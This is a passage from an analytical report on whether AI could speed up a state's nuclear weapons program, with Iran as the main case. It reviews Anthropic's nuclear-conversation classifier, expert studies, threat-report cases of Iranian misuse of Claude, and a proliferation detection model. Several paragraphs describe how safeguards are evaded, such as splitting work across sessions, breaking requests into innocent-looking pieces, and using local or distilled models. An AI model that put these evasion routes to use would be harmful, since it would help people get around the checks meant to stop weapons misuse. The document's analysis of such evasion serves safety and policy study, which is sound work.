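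The tests that Axios described also predate several generations of much more capable Anthropic models. Anthropic said in 2025 that its work with NNSA was continuing, but no results for those models are public either.

### The nuclear classifier

After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA listed signs that distinguish possible weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a security classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and they turned it into the classifier.

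NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic made improvements. In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

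The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and those misses made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2 = 0.73). If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80, so the perfect score on harmless prompts doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of false alarms.

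False alarms matter because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If 10 conversations in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 100 harmless conversations along with nine or ten harmful ones. Anthropic saw false alarms when it started using the classifier on part of its traffic. Events in the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as discussions of the news.

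The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. That is a fair test of whether it works outside the laboratory, but their prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic hasn't published a test against an expert trying to hide the purpose of their work.

Such an expert could get around Claude's safeguards in several ways. Weapons developers described in the September 2026 threat report split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed what they were doing. Much of what a nuclear program needs, such as general programming or help with foreign suppliers, may not look nuclear. A state could also use another company's model, since other developers don't have to adopt the approach Anthropic offered to share with them. When another laboratory trains a model on Claude's answers, as several Chinese laboratories have done without permission,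 the new model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards.

### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

The largest AI developers publish frameworks listing the capabilities that would lead them to add stronger safeguards. Three of these developers treated nuclear risk quite differently from one another in their 2025 versions.

Anthropic set one threshold for models that could significantly help people who have basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a higher one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs with expert teams. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracked biological and chemical risks but put nuclear and radiological risks in a lower tier, for areas that needed more research. Google DeepMind grouped nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones and based its threshold on help to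 actors with low to medium resources.

Only Anthropic's higher threshold describes anything like a threshold state. A model could save Iranian weapons engineers months of work and still fall below the others, as long as it didn't help anyone with fewer resources. Focusing on less-resourced actors is reasonable for a company worried mainly about mass-casualty terrorism, since far more people could attempt that than could run a national weapons program. But a company's statement that its model is below its own threshold may be no evidence of how much the model could help a state.

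### Whom the expert reviews had in mind

Without published trials, most of the public debate relies on expert opinion. The experts were often answering different questions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, examines malicious actors who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*. It concludes that their main obstacle is getting the material, not the knowledge, and that AI is more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones. It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than focusing on model capabilities.

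*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on the same series of workshops for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The experts there thought AI would help an attacker most with choosing a target and planning the attack, because a model can quickly combine large amounts of public information. Some of them weren't sure how much the newest models add, since older software can also sift through a lot of data.

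The workshops concentrated on theft and sabotage partly because participants could discuss them without classified weapons information. That focus was sensible, but it means their most reassuring conclusion doesn't apply to a threshold state. A terrorist group without highly enriched uranium can do little with advice on building a bomb. Iran already had the uranium in early 2025, so such advice could have shortened the slowest part of its work.

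Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 senior experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers. They reported the range of views without seeking a consensus, and they excluded help for low-capability actors from the study.

Several of the experts interviewed were seriously worried that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make secret uranium enrichment easier. For example, a model might help researchers recognize dead ends sooner or make specialized knowledge easier to find. They also stressed that a nuclear weapons enterprise is difficult to create and maintain.

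The interviewees' concern matters more for Iran since the June 2025 strikes, which may have made enrichment the slowest stage again. But Shaw and colleagues attribute it only to "multiple interviewees" and don't say how many.

Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) published a report, mainly about states, by a task force of senior US national security figures. The task force thought that computer-aided design, AI, 3D printing and specialized machine tools had together removed some of the technical obstacles to a bomb, and wrote that developing nuclear weapons "could become easier, faster, and cheaper" as a result.

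RAND's *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) drew on five workshops with specialists in AI safety and in deterring the use of such weapons. It listed research priorities covering states and other groups. RAND was still setting out this research in April 2026, which suggests that specialists didn't consider the matter settled.

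| Review | Whom it consulted | Whose activities it covers | Main point about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers and nuclear security experts | Thieves and saboteurs | Material is the main obstacle |
| Case Lackner and Kara | The same workshops, plus further consultations | Thieves and saboteurs | AI helps most with choosing targets and planning |
| Shaw and colleagues | 32 experts on nuclear security and technology | States and terrorists | Secret enrichment could become easier |
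| Belfer Center | A bipartisan US task force | Mainly states | Weapons could become easier to develop |
| Hersman and colleagues | Specialists in AI safety and deterrence | States and other groups | The effects need more research |

The first two of the five reviews describe the same discussion, held at workshops that the Frontier Model Forum paid for and VCDNP helped to run, so they are not independent of each other. None of the five includes a measurement of uplift. The reviews help identify what could go wrong, but they can't show how likely it is or how much time a state would save.

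Another VCDNP paper, *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2026), is broader still and covers how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next ten years. A ten-year outlook is of limited use for a question about Iran, where the official breakout estimates are in months.

### "Easier than ever" and the case of North Korea

The task force's chairs made a stronger claim in a September 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Vandenbroeck reproduced online in *The New Era of Nuclear Risk*. They wrote that technologies such as AI are "making it easier than ever for states to build the bomb" and that states can already use powerful models to turn nuclear material into weapons more quickly and cheaply.

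The task force's own report, published the same month, said more cautiously that building a bomb "could become" easier, and attributed this only partly to AI. The essay describes no test or program that would justify its stronger wording.

"Easier than ever" might be true even if AI has contributed little, because computers and machine tools have improved enormously since China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the basic science has spread. The claim is also only about technology. A state that starts a weapons program today faces satellites, sanctions and possibly airstrikes, so the whole project could be harder than in 1964 even if every technical step is easier.

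A WIRED article about the classifier, which Briefly carries online as *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, includes the counterargument that the original science is 80 years old and that North Korea developed nuclear weapons without help from a chatbot.

North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, before today's AI models existed. This is a good argument against the idea that states need AI to build nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that AI wouldn't save them time. Nobody knows how much sooner North Korea might have tested a device with the help of one of today's models. It also had human help, and the Belfer Center report notes that Pakistani nuclear technology ended up aiding its program.

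If AI makes a difference to any weapons program, it may be to one like Libya's, which failed despite help from the same Pakistani network that aided North Korea. The success of North Korea and other states without AI doesn't rule this out.

### What Iranians have used AI for

Iranian groups have used Claude, although Anthropic doesn't offer its services in Iran. The company's September 2026 threat report covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes several Iranian operations:

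- **Domestic surveillance.** Two linked units, which Anthropic associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies, ran 16 accounts. They used Claude to build software for monitoring Iranians and to analyze more than 155,000 social media posts. One unit belonged to an organization that claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a single year.
- **Propaganda.** Someone working alongside one of these units cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared material in advance for the supreme leader's succession. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also mentions Iran-linked influence campaigns in its summary of the report.
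- **Profiling people abroad.** One group automated its research on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and separately tried to make malicious software harder to recognize.
- **Tracking the US Navy.** Another collected public information on American naval forces in the region and used it to recommend targets.
- **Hacking.** A further operation used free accounts to develop malicious software and fake login pages aimed at Iranians.

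None of these cases concerned nuclear weapons. The report has sections on biological and conventional weapons but no section on nuclear weapons, and none of its six conventional weapons cases was in Iran.

The Iranian cases show that bodies linked to the Iranian state can get access to a leading US model and use it to do more work with fewer people. They also show that the safeguards are uneven. In the hacking operation, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the user broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. Claude also refused the surveillance units' explicit requests to profile people but helped with much of the software for doing so.

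In the case closest to a weapons program, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing guided rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

In all four cases where people used Claude to develop weapons software, they already had experience and access to the hardware, which is another reason to doubt tests built around novices. Anthropic couldn't observe how the Yemeni group would have done without Claude, so the case doesn't provide an estimate of the time saved. The group also couldn't know in advance from a model's advice whether its rocket would fly.

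The lack of a nuclear case in Anthropic's report is only weak evidence that Iran's weapons scientists aren't using AI, because the report covers a selection of notable cases and Anthropic sees only what happens on its own models. Suppose an analyst thinks there was a 50% chance that these scientists used Claude during the months the report covers, and a 20% chance that Anthropic would have caught and published it if they had. Finding no such case should lower the analyst's estimate only from 50% to about 44%.

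Iranian weapons scientists also have a particular reason to avoid Claude, because Anthropic shares what it finds with government authorities, which could expose them to attack. They would be safer using a model that runs on Iranian computers. A consultant has already built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that runs entirely on local models, and a Chinese military researcher used a privately hosted model alongside Claude. If Iran's weapons program uses AI in the same way, no AI company would see it.

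## Which delays AI could shorten and by how much

Without published experiments on how much time AI would save a nuclear weapons program, another approach is to look at what takes up a program's time and ask how much of it a model could speed up. The claim that AI shortens the time to a bomb depends on five premises:

1. A lack of knowledge is what holds the program up.
2. AI supplies that knowledge reliably.
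3. The state can obtain a capable model.
4. The time saved lies on the longest chain of dependent tasks.
5. Leaders would use the saving to get a bomb sooner.

If any of these conditions is false for a state, AI won't help it build a bomb sooner. Most of them can be partly true, so AI might save one state months and another almost no time.

### Whether knowledge is the obstacle

The political scientist Jacques Hymans shows in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that building a bomb became slower as the science spread, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. The economist Thomas Schelling had predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult. Hymans counts 17 states that launched a dedicated weapons project, leaving out those that only explored the idea.

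| Project launched | Projects | Succeeded by 2012 | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), blames management for slow and failed nuclear weapons projects. The early projects mostly let scientists and engineers control their own work. Many later ones were in states whose leaders could interfere at will and preferred flatterers to committed professionals. China under Mao Zedong might have gone the same way, but Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of its bomb project, put expertise ahead of political reliability and finished three years early. Iraq, by contrast, spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Lack of money doesn't explain the failures, since the countries that failed were richer on average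 than those that succeeded.

Better technical advice wouldn't have solved this problem, because a leader who overrules physicists can also overrule an AI model. Even if AI had shortened a 17-year project by a quarter, the project would still have taken almost 13 years, nearly twice as long as the average early project took without AI.

The pattern in Hymans's book rests on few cases, although the reviewers in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for security scholars, all praised the book. The 17-year average comes from three countries, South Africa (5 years), Pakistan (18) and North Korea (29, because Hymans counts the 2006 test as a failure). Hymans admits that all lists of past weapons projects are unreliable. He treats Iran's weapons work as one project that started in 1985, although US intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped its organized weapons work in 2003. Some of what looks like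 bad management may have been hesitation.

The list is also a poor guide to threshold states, because every state on it except India had to obtain fissile material after its project began. India already had separated material and still took ten years, perhaps more for political reasons than technical ones. Iran already had uranium close to weapon-grade in early 2025, and the State Department's one-year estimate for weaponization allowed for "assessed knowledge gaps". Missing knowledge therefore probably accounted for more of Iran's remaining delay than it did in most of the programs Hymans studied.

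### Why earlier outside help often failed

Weapons programs drew on outside expertise long before AI. States received sensitive nuclear technology from abroad at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success, according to Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025). He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: a new user gets access to it, puts it into use, and reorganizes existing work around it, and then other countries try to contain the effects. The technology can stall at any stage.

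Montgomery's main example is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from a European company and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they didn't explain the designers' choices. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to develop its centrifuge, while a group of home-grown programs elsewhere averaged two. Hymans recounts that Libya bought the equipment for a whole enrichment plant, but inspectors who came to remove it found much of it still in packing crates. The network also exposed its customers, because intelligence agencies could trace the parts.

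From this history, Montgomery concludes that new technologies, including AI, will probably have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. But he discusses AI mainly as a way to detect secret programs and hardly considers models that could do experts' work. His conclusion therefore depends on how closely AI resembles technologies like the centrifuge.

Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI spreads differently because so many people already use it. By contrast, few people outside the nuclear industry have any reason to learn to run a centrifuge. A model also has an advantage over stolen plans because an engineer can ask it questions. It may infer why a designer made a certain choice, although the inference may be wrong.

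The case of the weapons group in Yemen that Anthropic described in September 2026 supports the reply. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which the group ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code. The group evidently didn't need a strong industrial base or a mature research institution to start using AI this way.

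Allison and Herzog also expect AI to pass on tacit knowledge automatically and perhaps, combined with 3D printing, to help states get around suppliers. That would help with the later stages in Montgomery's account, when a state has to turn advice into working equipment with the workshops, suppliers and managers it has. But this is still a prediction. The Yemeni group's rocket test appears to have failed despite all the help it had with software, and Libya left equipment in its crates, which a chatbot wouldn't have changed.

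### Whether the answers are reliable

The relevant data are mostly secret and AI's answers are hard to check, which is the best reason to doubt that AI can reliably supply what a weapons program needs. In Bajema and Zarka's survey of specialists, 20 to 42 people answered each nuclear question, most of them from the United States and allied countries. They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning it helps most where expertise and resources already exist. Many of the experts interviewed added that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

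Bajema and Zarka finished their report in September 2025 after a year of work, so the experts were judging models that are now far out of date. Some of their doubts are less convincing today. In 2025 Allison and Herzog described a debate about whether language models can produce new scientific knowledge at all, but AI has since proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Bajema and Zarka expected AI's role to "expand dramatically" if models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology.

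Their points about secret data and physical testing still hold. AI has advanced fastest in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. A computer can verify a proof, and a programmer can run the code. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten is still useful if finding the right answer takes a minute. Some calculations in a weapons program are as easy to check, but other answers need an experiment that takes weeks, and a full test uses up a bomb's worth of uranium. AI's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it can speed up a program's calculations, but much weaker evidence that it can determine whether a device will work.

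Wrong answers are more dangerous in a badly managed program. After the Second World War, President Juan Perón of Argentina gave the physicist Ronald Richter a secret island laboratory to achieve controlled fusion. Four years later Perón announced that Richter had succeeded, but it soon became clear that Richter had misread his experiment. Hymans uses the story to show how hard it is for poorly run programs to tell real experts from impostors. Such programs would have the same trouble with a model that gives confident wrong answers, especially if the leader has sidelined the people who could spot the errors.

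### Whether a state can get a capable model

A state could avoid AI companies' safeguards by building its own model, but Bajema and Zarka point out that custom models need computing power, carefully prepared data and specialists, which favors advanced countries. Teams also rarely have skills in both AI and nuclear engineering.

Open-weight models largely remove this obstacle for a program that avoids American AI services for fear of exposure. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a model and run it privately. In late 2026, the best of these models are some months behind the strongest closed ones but well ahead of those the experts were judging in 2025.

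Allison and Herzog want export controls to cover open-weight models that a state could adapt for weapons work. Such controls might limit access to future models, but not to copies people have already downloaded. A secret program would still need its own computers, since it could hardly rent them from a foreign company, but running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Of the five premises, this one now has the best support.

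### Whether the saving is on the longest chain

A project's critical path is its slowest chain of dependent tasks. Speeding up a task outside that chain doesn't finish the project any sooner.

The six-month scenario described earlier has four months of preparation, which can overlap with enrichment, and two months of finishing work that needs the uranium. Suppose AI cuts the preparation to two months.

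- If enrichment takes a week, the total falls from six months to four.
- If enrichment takes three months, the total falls from six months to five, because enrichment is now slower than preparation.
- If enrichment takes eight months, the total is ten months both with and without AI.

The same advice from the same model, given equally well, saves two months, one month or no time, depending on the case. Since the June 2025 strikes, nobody outside Iran has known which case is closest to Iran's situation.

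AI could also speed up parts of fissile material production. But Bajema and Zarka call acquiring and processing this material the fundamental challenge of a nuclear program, and note that AI can't produce it. Even Allison and Herzog, who are much more worried about AI, accept this limit. If a state has a fixed number of working centrifuges, advice from AI might help it run them with fewer breakdowns, but it would still have to wait for them to enrich the uranium.

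### Whether leaders would use it

Many leaders who could have had a bomb never tried to get one. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members that know how to produce fissile material and haven't built weapons. Montgomery thinks the lack of a clear motive helped keep Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring the idea. For three years, Iran stayed within one or two weeks of producing weapon-grade uranium without racing to do so. Speeding up the work doesn't help a leader who doesn't want a bomb or who fears how other countries would respond.

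Allison and Herzog argue that AI could change whether a state decides to build a bomb, since a state discouraged by the difficulty might come to see the project as feasible. That argument is stronger for a state that has barely started than for Iran, whose leaders have believed for years that they could build a bomb.

Leaders who do want a bomb might also use the time AI saves for something other than finishing sooner. A government that saved three months could use them to recheck its design or start work on a missile warhead. It could also wait, knowing that it could now finish faster if it had to.

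### A formula for the time saved

Suppose that a state does decide to build a bomb as fast as it can. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much time AI would save:

new time = old time × [(1 − f) + f/s]

Here f is the share of the longest chain of tasks that is limited by analysis, such as reading, calculating, designing and interpreting results. AI makes that share s times faster. The rest, 1 − f, is physical work, waiting and organization, which the formula leaves unchanged. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

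If f is 0.3, a program that would need 12 months without AI, close to the latest published US estimate for Iran, would spend 3.6 of those months on analysis. A tenfold speed-up would cut that to about 11 days and the total to 8.8 months. Even if AI did all the analysis instantly, the program would need 8.4 months.

| Share limited by analysis (f) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
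| 0.1 | 11.4 months | 10.9 months | 10.8 months |
| 0.3 | 10.2 months | 8.8 months | 8.4 months |
| 0.5 | 9.0 months | 6.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.7 | 7.8 months | 4.4 months | 3.6 months |

Doubling the speed of analysis achieves half of the largest possible saving, and a tenfold speed-up achieves nine-tenths of it. After that, a better model makes little difference unless it also shortens the physical work. The value of f, the share of the program's time that analysis takes up, matters much more. With a tenfold speed-up, the predicted timeline is 10.9 months if f is one-tenth and 4.4 months if it is seven-tenths.

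No published study measures f for a nuclear weapons program, so 0.3 is only an illustration. Researchers could estimate s by timing engineers on unclassified tasks, but f depends on what work each program has left. In early 1979, South Africa had built its devices except for the nuclear cores and was waiting for uranium, so f was probably close to zero. In early 2025, Iran had the uranium but had not finished a weapon, so its f was probably much higher.

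The formula can overstate the time saved because it ignores mistakes. With f at 0.3 and a tenfold speed-up, AI saves about 3.2 months. One piece of bad advice that led to a failed attempt and delayed the program by four months would more than cancel that gain.

This calculation can also understate the saving, because a team with better predictions may need fewer experiments. Suppose the 8.4 months of other work include three two-month rounds of building and testing. If AI makes one round unnecessary, the total falls from 8.8 months to 6.8. That saves over five times as much as making the analysis instant instead of ten times as fast. A model's accuracy could therefore matter more than its speed.

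### States at the threshold and states years away

AI could save more time for a state that would need ten years to build a bomb. With the same values, f at 0.3 and a tenfold speed-up, its program would take about 7.3 years, a saving of 2.7 years compared with about three months for the one-year program. But such a state has to build plants, find suppliers and train a workforce, so analysis probably limits a smaller share of its time. If f is 0.1, the program would still take about 9.1 years. Hymans's findings also apply most directly to such a state, because a longer program leaves more time for mismanagement.

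Bajema and Zarka expect states with strong technical expertise and resources to benefit most, but they also think AI may matter more to countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. A threshold state fits both descriptions because it has skilled people who can use a model's advice and problems it hasn't yet solved. Its program may therefore gain proportionally more than a beginner's or an established nuclear power's.

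Small time savings can also change how close to a bomb other governments think a state is. Levite and Dalton use a scale on which the threshold begins about six months from a first device, so a state eight months away is still only hedging. If AI cut that state's remaining time by 27%, as in the 12-month example, it would be 5.8 months away and would have crossed the threshold without adding a centrifuge or enriching more uranium.

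## A model of AI on both sides of hiding and detection

A state that uses AI to build a bomb faster still has to keep other governments from noticing and stopping it. AI might help it hide, but might also help others detect it. Allison and Herzog modeled both effects mathematically in a 2025 article. The article won a best-paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis, according to Herzog's *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award* (2025). The model estimates how many secret weapons programs would go undetected over ten years, but not how many months AI would take off the time to a bomb.

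### What each side gains

Allison and Herzog think AI models, modern manufacturing and simulation software shrink the operation a state must hide. A program with fewer specialists and smaller buildings gives intelligence agencies less to notice. AI can also produce false evidence. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a summary from the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory, lists manipulated satellite images among the risks.

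AI is already helping inspectors at declared sites. Inspectors in the European Union have to check thousands of hours of footage from nuclear plants. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes an AI tool that cut the events needing close manual review from 700 in six months to 11, reportedly without missing anything important. Such tools could also save the IAEA a lot of time, since it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025 and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

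But inspectors can install cameras only where a state lets them, so faster review of the footage doesn't help them find a secret plant. To find one, the IAEA relies partly on satellite images and published information, which AI already helps it analyze. Judging what a suspicious building is for remains difficult. Stanford HAI, announcing a 2024 talk on thermal satellite images, said that nobody had a way to determine automatically whether a site was making nuclear weapons. AI has improved since then, but a better model can't recover evidence that the image doesn't contain.

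Experts at an IAEA workshop in January 2025 also concluded that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*. Some of their reasons are out of date, such as the claim that AI doesn't reason. The agency will probably still want people to make the final judgment, because it has to defend any accusation it makes against a member state.

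### How the model works

Allison and Herzog represent the two sides with two indices. P is proliferators' ability to avoid detection (not the preparation time that P stood for earlier), and D is the rest of the world's ability to detect them. P starts at 20 in 2025 and D at 50, so the gap, P − D, starts at −30.

P grows smoothly along an S-shaped curve, because companies keep improving general-purpose technology for commercial reasons:

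P = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

t is the number of years since the start, and g sets the speed of growth. The ceiling of 120 stands for physical limits that better advice can't remove. D rises in steps, from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7, because detection has tended to improve after crises. For example, the IAEA gained wider inspection rights after the discovery of Iraq's hidden program in 1991.

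The gap then determines the chance of detecting a secret program:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

If detectors are far ahead, the chance of detection is almost 100%. It is 55% if the sides are level and 10% if proliferators are far ahead. Allison and Herzog set the minimum at 10% to allow for leaks and lucky discoveries.

The model uses a 5% chance each year that some state starts a secret weapons program, based on a 0.5% chance for each of about ten technologically advanced states. The paper compares this rate with the four secret efforts uncovered since 1991. Two of those began before 1991, and leaving them out gives about 6% a year. The count includes only programs that were discovered, so the true rate could be higher.

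An attempt rate of 5% a year means an average of half an attempt over ten years. The model multiplies the attempt rate by the chance of escaping detection and adds up the results over the decade to get the expected number of undetected attempts.

Allison and Herzog run this calculation for three growth paths:

- On the "Limited AI" path, growth starts at a rate that would double P every 36 months, like the spread of 3D printing.
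- On the "Disruptive AI" path, the doubling time is 25 months, the interval between OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3.
- On the "Transformative AI" path, it is seven months, which they treat as the upper end of current uncertainty.

They also test two changes. The first is a large early investment in detection, which they call a "moonshot". It raises D by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. The second lets more states try as hiding gets easier, so the attempt rate climbs toward four times its normal level once P is well ahead.

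| Undetected attempts in ten years | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Early detection investment | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Attempts rise with opportunity | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Both changes | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

These are average numbers of attempts, not probabilities. An average of 0.40 corresponds to a 33% chance of at least one undetected attempt, and 1.44 to a 76% chance.

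### Why the crossing date matters most

The chance of detection drops from nearly 100% to nearly 10% within a narrow band around the point where P overtakes D. Before then, almost no attempt escapes. Afterwards, undetected attempts accumulate at about 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 a year. Without the rise in attempts, the results therefore reduce to a simple approximation:

undetected attempts ≈ 0.045 × years in which P exceeds D

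| Path | P overtakes D after | Years ahead, out of ten | 0.045 × years ahead | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.27 years | 3.73 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.37 years | 5.63 | 0.253 | 0.261 |
| Transformative AI | 1.07 years | 8.93 | 0.402 | 0.403 |
| Limited AI with investment | 10.3 years | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI with investment | 7.21 years | 2.79 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
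| Transformative AI with investment | 1.41 years | 8.59 | 0.387 | 0.388 |

The investment achieves so little on the fastest path because it delays the crossing by only about four months. On the slowest path it seems to remove nearly all the risk, partly because Allison and Herzog stop counting after ten years, about four months before P overtakes D. Over fifteen years, with no further upgrades, the approximation gives 0.39 undetected attempts without the investment and 0.21 with it, a cut of about half rather than 98%.

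P eventually overtakes D on every path because of the numbers that Allison and Herzog chose. P can reach 120, whereas D stops at 59, or at 82 with the investment. The other ceilings they tested for P, from 100 to 140, are also all above 82. The model can therefore show how the timing of a crossing affects the risk, but it isn't evidence that AI will put proliferators ahead.

The baseline can't exceed 0.45, its value if proliferators had the advantage for ten full years, so AI progress faster than the "Transformative AI" path would add at most 0.05 to it. The much larger figure of 1.44 comes from assuming that more states would try to acquire nuclear weapons.

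The early investment reduces that 1.44 to 0.90 because it holds P's final lead to 38 points instead of 61, so fewer states start a program. It barely improves the chance of catching any one program. The attempt rate rises fastest around a lead of 40 points, a threshold that Allison and Herzog chose for "plausibility rather than precedent". If it rose fastest around 20 points instead, the investment would discourage far fewer states.

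The figures for rising attempts also don't quite follow from the published settings. Solving the printed equations gives about 1.34 on the fastest path and 0.43 on the middle one, instead of the published 1.44 and 0.36. Making attempts rise about twice as sharply gives results close to both published figures, so they may come from a different setting than the one printed.

### Assumptions that nobody has measured

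P and D have no units, and nobody has measured either. The starting gap of −30 is an assumption that detectors are now well ahead. Allison and Herzog say the results hold for other starting gaps as long as detectors start ahead.

The growth rates come from real trends in other things. The length of the longest tasks that leading AI models could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by METR, an organization that tests AI models. That trend does not directly measure how well a state can hide a weapons program. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even general capability is becoming harder to track.

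Allison and Herzog say they set the slope in the detection formula to 0.4 to match an IAEA standard of about 90% detection. But with the starting gap of −30, that slope gives a detection chance of more than 99.99%. The chance is 90% only when detectors are about five points ahead. Starting at 90% would require a slope of about 0.07. With that slope, the baseline number of undetected attempts on the slowest path would barely change, rising from 0.17 to about 0.18. The change matters much more for the early investment, which would then leave about 0.05 undetected attempts instead of almost none, even if it still made the slope 50% steeper, as in the original.

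The 90% figure is a weak basis for the model. The IAEA's advisers proposed its detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Allison and Herzog also apply the standard to secret plants, although it concerns the diversion of nuclear material, usually from places that inspectors visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of past monitoring systems, finds that IAEA safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, especially before the 1990s. The weapons programs behind those facilities were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb, so the record supports some optimism, but not the assumption that inspectors are almost certain to detect a secret plant.

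The article also prints its first detection formula with the wrong sign, and an appendix repeats the error. As printed, the formula makes detection more likely the further ahead proliferators get. The formula given above, which appears later in the article, has the right sign and reproduces the published baseline results, so the error doesn't seem to have affected the calculations.

Two omissions matter more for Iran. First, D never falls in the model, yet inspectors lost much of their access to Iran's sites in June 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. If D dropped by 15 points in the first year on the slowest path and the usual upgrades still followed, P would overtake D after about four years instead of six. Undetected attempts would rise from 0.17 to about 0.27, slightly more than on the "Disruptive AI" path. In the model, then, losing inspectors could be as harmful as much faster improvement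 in AI. Second, the model uses a single global value for D, even though inspectors may have excellent access in Japan and almost none in Iran.

The model also treats detection as a single, instantaneous event. It counts a program discovered in its last week as a success for detectors, even if the response margin is too short to stop the program.

Nobody can convert the model's results into a shorter timeline for Iran. If AI cut a year of weapons work to nine months, the results would change only if the shorter program also became easier to hide, and the model has no equation linking a program's length to how easily it can be hidden.

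### What Allison and Herzog conclude

The paper presents the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. It acknowledges that a decision to build a bomb depends on alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, which the attempt rate leaves out, and that states' decisions influence one another. It also describes the ceiling on P as stylized and the 10% minimum chance of detection as arguably too pessimistic.

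They mainly recommend investing early in detection, through a joint effort by governments, inspection agencies and technology companies. This effort would fund prototypes and test new ways of evading detection before any state used them. They also want inspection agencies to work more like startups, and treaties to allow for new monitoring methods. If AI improves as fast as on the "Transformative AI" path, they expect better detectors to achieve less than controls on the technology and efforts to reduce states' desire for the bomb.

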